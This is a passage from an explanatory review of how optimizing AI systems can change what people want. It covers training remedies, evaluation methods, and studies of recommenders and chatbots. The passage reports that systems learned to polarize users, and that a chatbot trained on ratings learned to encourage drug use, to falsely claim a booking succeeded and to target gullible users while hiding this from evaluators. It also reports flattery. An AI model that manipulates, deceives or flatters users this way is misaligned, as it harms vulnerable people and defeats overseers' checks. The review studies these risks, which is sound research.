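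Cooperation had another cause besides selection among learners. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, although the designers had set it to ignore future rewards. A learner that mostly repeats its last action usually cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its estimates therefore make cooperation look at least as good as defection, even though defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round.

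The proposed remedy was context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of its investment goes to whichever learner comes next. This brought cooperation down to near-normal levels in most versions of the game. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further.

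The simulation is designed so that some drift always occurs, so it provides little evidence of how much drift real recommenders cause. The more general lesson about selection is harder to dismiss, because a company that tries several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the most active users after six months is selecting for six-month effects, whatever horizon it used to train each version.

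### Withholding credit for changed preferences

Another approach puts no limit on how far ahead the system plans but changes what counts towards its score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes the idea with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One path runs from the system's action to the reward through the state of the world, and another runs through the person's preferences. An arrow also runs from the world to the preferences, because what happens to people affects what they want.

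To score an action *a*, the method cuts every route from the action to the preferences, including the one that passes through the world. It then fills in the preferences the person would have had if the system had taken some default action *ā*:

score of *a* = *U*(world after *a*; preferences after *ā*)

In a small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path earns a reward of 10, but a man is standing on it, and the long path earns 1. An ordinary agent pushes the man into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates as if he will stay where he is whatever it does. By that calculation, pushing him gains nothing, so it takes the long path. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

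This works well for Mara if the designer fills in whatever she wants at the time of each decision. At the start, the optimizer calculates as if she will want to perform no matter what it does, so REPLACE scores badly. It also has no reason to choose FREEZE, because preventing a change of mind can't raise a score that ignores such changes. Once she wants to teach, the optimizer uses that preference and helps her teach, which gives the same result as HELP.

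Under this method, the optimizer no longer aims to change preferences, but it can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, meaning that actions not aimed at people's preferences rarely harm those preferences. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

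Removing the incentive from the news recommender slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it. The change caused little loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift. An accurate one causes more, because it keeps showing people the topics they already like.

Another weakness is that the training does nothing to discourage carelessness. When Farquhar and colleagues made the ice-cream agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the man in by mistake and then took the short path, and its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. An optimizer that changed Mara's wish by accident would likewise go on to serve the new wish, though that may be what she wants by then.

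A path-specific score that ignores effects on preferences also ignores harm done by changing them. For example, the content that most interests someone today might radicalize him, and the score would not count that. Carroll and colleagues imagine Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he led it. If the designer keeps his present ambition fixed in the score, the optimizer should encourage him to become a poet and to remain one. If the designer instead updates the ambition at each step, the optimizer should still encourage him to become a poet, and will help him leave only after he is miserable.

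A designer also has to estimate the score. Over more than one step, no experiment can measure it directly, because nobody can observe both what happens when the optimizer helps Mara and what she would have wanted if it hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on simulation or further assumptions. The designer must also be able to observe preferences, at least partly, and decide which parts of a person the system may try to influence. For the recommender, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as off limits but allowed the system to build loyalty by giving good service.

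### Penalizing the change

Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty can discourage side effects as well as deliberate influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) start from records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. They train a model to infer preferences that would explain each person's next choice. Before anyone uses a new recommender, they simulate what it would show a person, what she would choose and what she would then prefer, over as many steps as they need.

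They then have to decide which changes to worry about. Nobody has a full list of bad ones, so they define "safe shifts" and treat anything far from these as suspect. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that a recommender would cause if it picked items at random, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is the value of the chosen items under the preferences the recommender induced, minus their value under the safe preferences. The distance is large if people love what they chose but would have disliked it under the safe preferences.

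Finally, they trained a recommender on the sum of three scores. Each score values the recommended items by a different set of preferences: those the recommender induces, those users started with, and those they would have under random recommendations. They tested this on simulated users whose choices were less random under some preferences than others, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward the preferences that made them more predictable. The table gives the average totals when the training had access to the true rules for how users changed.

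| Value of the chosen items by | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences the recommender induced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty did best when judged by the preferences it had produced, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. A recommender trained on the penalized objective should score well on the quantities in that objective, so the result mostly shows that the training worked. It doesn't show that the preference changes prevented by the penalty were bad for anyone. Carroll and colleagues also built the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would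 increase the recommender's reward.

In practice, a designer would have only the learned model of how users change. Training with that model worked almost as well, with scores of 5.48 by induced preferences and 5.61 by initial ones. The model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated the sum of the three scores for an unpenalized recommender at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimates still ranked the penalized recommender higher, but a designer who used them to decide whether a system was safe to release would have been too optimistic.

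Mara's result depends on the prediction of what she would have come to want without the optimizer. The table gives her total score by the desires she has at the time, by her first-year desires and by the predicted desires.

| Policy | Sum if she would have kept wanting to perform | Sum if she would have come to want to teach after five years |
|---|---|---|
| HELP | 70 + 30 + 30 = 130 | 70 + 30 + 70 = 170 |
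| REPLACE | 80 − 100 − 100 = −120 | 80 − 100 − 100 = −120 |
| FREEZE | 60 + 60 + 60 = 180 | 60 + 60 + 30 = 150 |

The penalty rules out REPLACE either way. But if the model predicts that Mara would never have thought of teaching, the optimizer will keep her performing. This kind of penalty applies to any change the designer didn't foresee, including good ones.

### A budget for influence

A designer could instead allow a limited amount of change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose this as one of several constraints on systems that interact with people for a long time. They compare the preferences a person would have at time *t* under the system's policy π with those she would have under a baseline policy π₀:

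Δ(*t*) = *d*(average preferences at *t* under π, average preferences at *t* under π₀)

Here *d* is a measure of distance, and each average covers the different ways events could turn out. The policy is acceptable only if

Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ for every *t*

*B* is the total budget for influence. The second limit is meant to restrict how fast the person changes, but as written it restricts how far they may be from the baseline at any moment, so it allows a sudden jump that stays within δ of the baseline. Averaging also creates a loophole. If Mara would otherwise be indifferent to music, a system equally likely to make her love or hate it could leave the average at indifference and use none of the budget.

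Suppose the distance is 1 in each year that Mara wants something she wouldn't have wanted under the baseline, and that under the baseline she would have kept wanting to perform. HELP then uses 5 units, because she wants to teach in the last five years, and REPLACE uses 9. A budget between those figures would allow HELP and rule out REPLACE, but it would still allow the optimizer to replace her wish later. An optimizer that could change her wish in a month could help her perform for almost five years and then replace the wish. That would also use 5 units, and it would score about 79, compared with 70 for HELP.

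Kanwal and Tran do not specify the distance measure, either limit or the baseline, and they report no experiments. They suggest that minimal intervention may be a suitable baseline in some settings, and that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline limits manipulation but can't justify helping someone whose present course involves addiction or violence.

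Whoever sets these numbers decides how much a system may change people, so a company that profits from the change shouldn't set them. Such a company could allow itself more influence through its choice of baseline than through the size of the budget. If the baseline is whatever app Mara would otherwise have used, a recommender as manipulative as its rivals could have a measured influence of zero. Mara could set her own budget before she starts using the system, but she would need a way to tell what a unit of influence means in her life.

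### Uncertainty about what people want

Russell instead proposes an assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on how well events satisfy the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The machine gains by letting her stop it, because her objection is evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to Mara wanting to perform and wanting to teach, and could satisfy either wish to a degree of 0.6. Its expected score is 3 a year if it guesses, because the wrong career scores 0, and 6 a year if it asks her.

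The basic game treats Mara's preferences as fixed, so it has no option like REPLACE. If we add one and score each year by what she wants that year, replacing her wish scores 10 a year once the change is complete, 4 more than asking and 7 more than guessing. When she can't easily explain what she wants, uncertainty even strengthens the incentive to change her, because the machine doesn't have to ask about a wish it chose.

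A system can also do better on its objective by making people easier to learn about. In the simulation of recommenders, the unpenalized long-horizon system drove users towards a region where their choices were more predictable, much as Russell had warned about systems that maximize click-through. Complete knowledge would not solve the problem. In their later work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows everyone's preferences and how they change, and under many objectives it still does better by influencing people.

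The designer could define the payoff by what Mara wanted at the start, which would make REPLACE useless. But the machine would have to interpret her later wish to teach either as a clue to what she had wanted all along or as a mistake.

Kanwal and Tran suggest a more cautious use of uncertainty, in which a system does more to keep someone's options open when it is less sure what she wants. This would discourage an optimizer from closing the concert halls to Mara while it was unsure what she wanted. They recognize that the system must also protect her ability to revise what she believes and wants, since open concert halls are of little use to her if the optimizer has made her indifferent to music. But the protection weakens as the system becomes more certain of what she wants, and an optimizer can become more certain by making her easier to predict.

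## Testing whether a system changes what people want

None of these training methods guarantees that a system won't change people's preferences, so someone has to check. Suppose Mara uses an advice app for a year and then no longer wants to perform. An evaluator who suspects the app of something like REPLACE has to establish four separate claims.

| Claim | What would support it | How it could be false |
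|---|---|---|
| Mara's preferences changed | She gives the new answer repeatedly and acts on it | She answers such questions inconsistently anyway |
| The app changed them | Similar people, chosen at random to go without the app, changed less | She would have lost interest in performing without it |
| The app's objective rewarded the change | The app scores higher than it would have if she had not changed | The change was a side effect |
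| The change was bad | A standard that does not come from her new preferences | She found something she likes better |

Evidence that a system changes what people want may not show that it has an incentive to do so, or that the change is unwelcome. Farquhar and colleagues' random recommender, for instance, shifted users' interests though nothing rewarded it for doing so. An app that scores higher once Bob starts to enjoy his physiotherapy has an incentive to change him, but he may be glad of the change.

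### How much people change anyway

People often answer the same question differently even when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of them came up twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and they were less consistent when the choice was harder.

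Inconsistency of this size can look like influence. Suppose 500 users want to perform, 500 want to teach, and each gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Of the 500 who first say "perform", 90 will say "teach" when the evaluator asks again, although nobody's preference has changed. An evaluator who followed only those who first said "perform" would conclude that the app had converted 18 per cent of them. The same number switch in the other direction, so the averages for all 1,000 users stay the same.

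People may also sometimes change their answers because they have genuinely changed their minds. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants considered fewer facts about the patients over time, while others seemed to answer more randomly. They argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but a record of choices doesn't show what caused a change.

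To separate a system's influence from ordinary change, an evaluator needs people who don't use it:

effect of the system = average change with it − average change without it

This works best if the evaluator assigns people to the two groups at random, because otherwise the groups may differ from the start. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues that illustrates the risk. The kinds of chatbot use that the researchers assigned at random had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or they may have used the chatbot more because they were already lonely.

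### Simulated users

In a simulation, the evaluator knows what every user wants and can rerun the same events with a different system. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, first circulated in 2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simulation to study what they call user tampering, in which a recommender changes users' opinions to raise later engagement.

Their simulated recommender shows each user 30 articles, choosing each one from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. One user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the others. Articles from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Showing this user only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough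 to raise her chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 75 per cent (eight is an invented figure), showing those first and then 22 left-wing articles would get an average of 17.3 clicks (0.8 + 16.5).

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning, and it learned a plan of this kind for users on both sides. It spent about a quarter of the time identifying which side a user was on, another quarter showing mostly opposing articles, and the remaining half showing articles the user liked more than before. It did the same to users who were not in its training. A much simpler rule, which recommended at random for ten articles and then kept to whichever source had done best, got about as many clicks. Deliberately polarizing users therefore added little engagement, but repeated training runs kept producing this behavior.

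Kasirzadeh and Evans also propose a test for whether an objective has rewarded influence. The evaluator trains the recommender as usual, then repeats the training in an imaginary world where recommendations can't affect what users later like. If the two resulting recommenders would act differently in any situation, the ordinary one is exploiting its influence. The evaluator would need several training runs, because two runs can differ by chance. The test also flags influence that nobody would mind. A recommender that avoids clickbait because clickbait would disillusion users fails, since the one trained in the imaginary world would have no incentive to avoid it.

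In the simulation, the recommender changed what users liked, and its objective rewarded the change. But Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into the simulated users, so their simulation, like the 2022 penalty experiment, can't show how often real recommenders do this.

Researchers later studied the same question in chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot already trained to avoid harmful replies. They trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. At first they made every user easy to exploit, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users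 that it had booked their ticket, the kind of deception that Lang and colleagues had analysed in theory. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and more of them went ahead.

Williams and colleagues then made only some users exploitable and gave them a background that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else sound advice.

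An evaluator could easily miss this. If 2 per cent of users are exploitable, and all of them but nobody else get harmful replies, an evaluator who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 per cent chance of seeing no harmful reply. Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) did worse, because the chatbot trained with 2 per cent exploitable users scored about the same on them as before training.

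The remedies had mixed results. Adding safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket but led it to talk users out of the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The chatbot's written reasoning was also unreliable for detecting harm, because the chatbot nearly always described the harmful reply as good for the user.

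The experiment is good evidence that training on ratings can reward manipulation few people would defend, such as encouraging a drug habit. It is weaker evidence about changing preferences, since many of the simulated users already wanted the drugs when the conversation started. The smoking case comes closer to showing a changed preference, but Williams and colleagues had users give better ratings after going ahead with smoking, a setup the researchers admit is unrealistic.

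### Conversations with real people

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether an ordinary conversation with a chatbot changes what people consider important. Each of 200 US adults wrote advice for three strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current one. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The chatbots were told to help people think and never to recommend anything.

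The main score was the weight a person gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the weight given to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Compared with the readers, people who had talked to ChatGPT shifted towards personal values by 0.43 points on a six-point scale, those who had talked to Claude by 0.38, and those who had talked to Gemini by 0.31. These differences are between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences were close to zero.

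The readers' scores also drifted towards personal values over the three tasks, so without that comparison group Rahman and colleagues would have overestimated the chatbots' effect. Participants' opinions of their chatbot did not reliably predict how far their scores moved, which suggests that asking users about a system is a poor way to detect its influence. The conversations took several minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time might explain part of the shift.

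This is evidence that the conversations changed people's stated priorities, at least briefly. It doesn't show whether any company's training rewards such a shift, or whether the shift was bad. Even a change that fades by the next task can have lasting effects, for example if someone accepts a job before it fades.

The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgments. Their judgments changed, and the change lasted two weeks. Chats with a neutral chatbot had no such effect, although participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Rahman and colleagues also cite work in which long conversations with a chatbot lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Those conversations changed beliefs rather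 than preferences, and most people would call the change an improvement, so a lasting effect isn't proof of harm.

### Flattery

Chatbots that flatter people provide better evidence about incentives, because experimenters can measure both the flattery's effect on users and how users rate it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then had 800 participants each discuss a real conflict from their own life for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1.0 points more in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

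Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. A company that trained on such ratings would be rewarding flattery, but it would not necessarily be rewarding the change in what users intend to do. If people simply enjoy agreement, their reluctance to apologize is a side effect. To find out, an evaluator would have to test whether users whose intentions changed gave higher ratings than equally flattered users whose intentions did not.

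The size of the effect also depends on what the flattering reply is compared with. In a companion experiment, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with other people's view that they were wrong. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of the flattery with any effect of the criticism.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, one that challenged users, and no chatbot. For three weeks, 1,364 US participants either discussed personal matters with their assigned chatbot every other day or went without one. People usually preferred to take such matters to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the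 sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted until the end of the study.

This is probably the clearest evidence from these trials of a change in what people want, since it concerns whom they would turn to for advice. Some evidence suggests the change was bad. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and someone who has found a better source of advice might reasonably become less satisfied with the old one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three chatbots, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Competition for users could therefore favour flattering chatbots even if no company trained on ratings.

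### Switching a feed on or off

Social media platforms can test influence on a larger scale by changing how they rank posts. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and levels of polarization did not change significantly.

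A ranked feed may have influenced people even if turning it off doesn't change their views. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards more conservative positions on several current political issues. Those who switched the other way did not move back to a comparable degree. One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch.

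An evaluator who removes a system from people who have used it for years therefore measures what happens when they stop, which may be very different from what would have happened if they had never started. Such a test would miss the change in Mara after REPLACE, because she would go on wanting what the app had taught her to want even if someone deleted it.

The X experiment shows that a ranking system can change political opinions. It doesn't show that the ranking objective rewarded this change, since posts that attract attention might shift opinions whether or not the shift makes users more active. People would also disagree about whether the change was bad.

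### Systems already in use

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check. Results from its usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The episode offers real-world support for the concern Williams and colleagues had raised about training on ratings. But OpenAI's account describes the model's behaviour and does not measure whether anyone's preferences changed.

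*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The researchers used another Claude model, instead of reading the conversations themselves, to identify those that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her own values. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three.

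Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that the chatbot had written for her. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but detected no distorted value judgments. The last result is the most relevant to preference change, but it offers limited reassurance, because someone whose values a chatbot has successfully changed has no reason to express regret. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not see changes that built up over months. They treat their figures as lower bounds.

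In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of such conversations also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Either pattern could have an innocent explanation, such as a change in who leaves ratings. The higher rate of thumbs-ups still gives a company reason not to train on ratings alone.

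### A checklist for an evaluator

An evaluator who wants evidence for all four claims could do the following.

- Record what people want before they first use the system, and ask some questions twice to measure ordinary inconsistency.
- Assign new users at random to the system, to a simpler alternative, or to neither.
- Ask again months after people have stopped using the system, as well as straight afterwards.
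- Report results separately for people who are lonely, very young or unusually trusting, because an average can hide harm to a small group.
- Check whether users whose preferences changed raise the system's score by more than similar users whose preferences did not.
- Decide in advance what would make a change bad, for example that people object to it once they learn how it came about.

The hardest part is measuring slow changes. The trials described here lasted between half an hour and three months, whereas a system could influence someone for decades. Small effects also require many participants. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups takes about 16/*d*² people in each, so a difference of 0.2 takes 400 people per group and a difference of 0.05 takes 6,400. A large platform could find that many users and keep some of them on a simple version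 for years, but few outside researchers could.

Even that might not give a credible baseline. The people on the simple version would still have friends, colleagues and children who used the full one, and would read and watch things made for an audience the full version had shaped. If the system changed what a whole society wanted, both groups would change together, and the measured effect could be zero.
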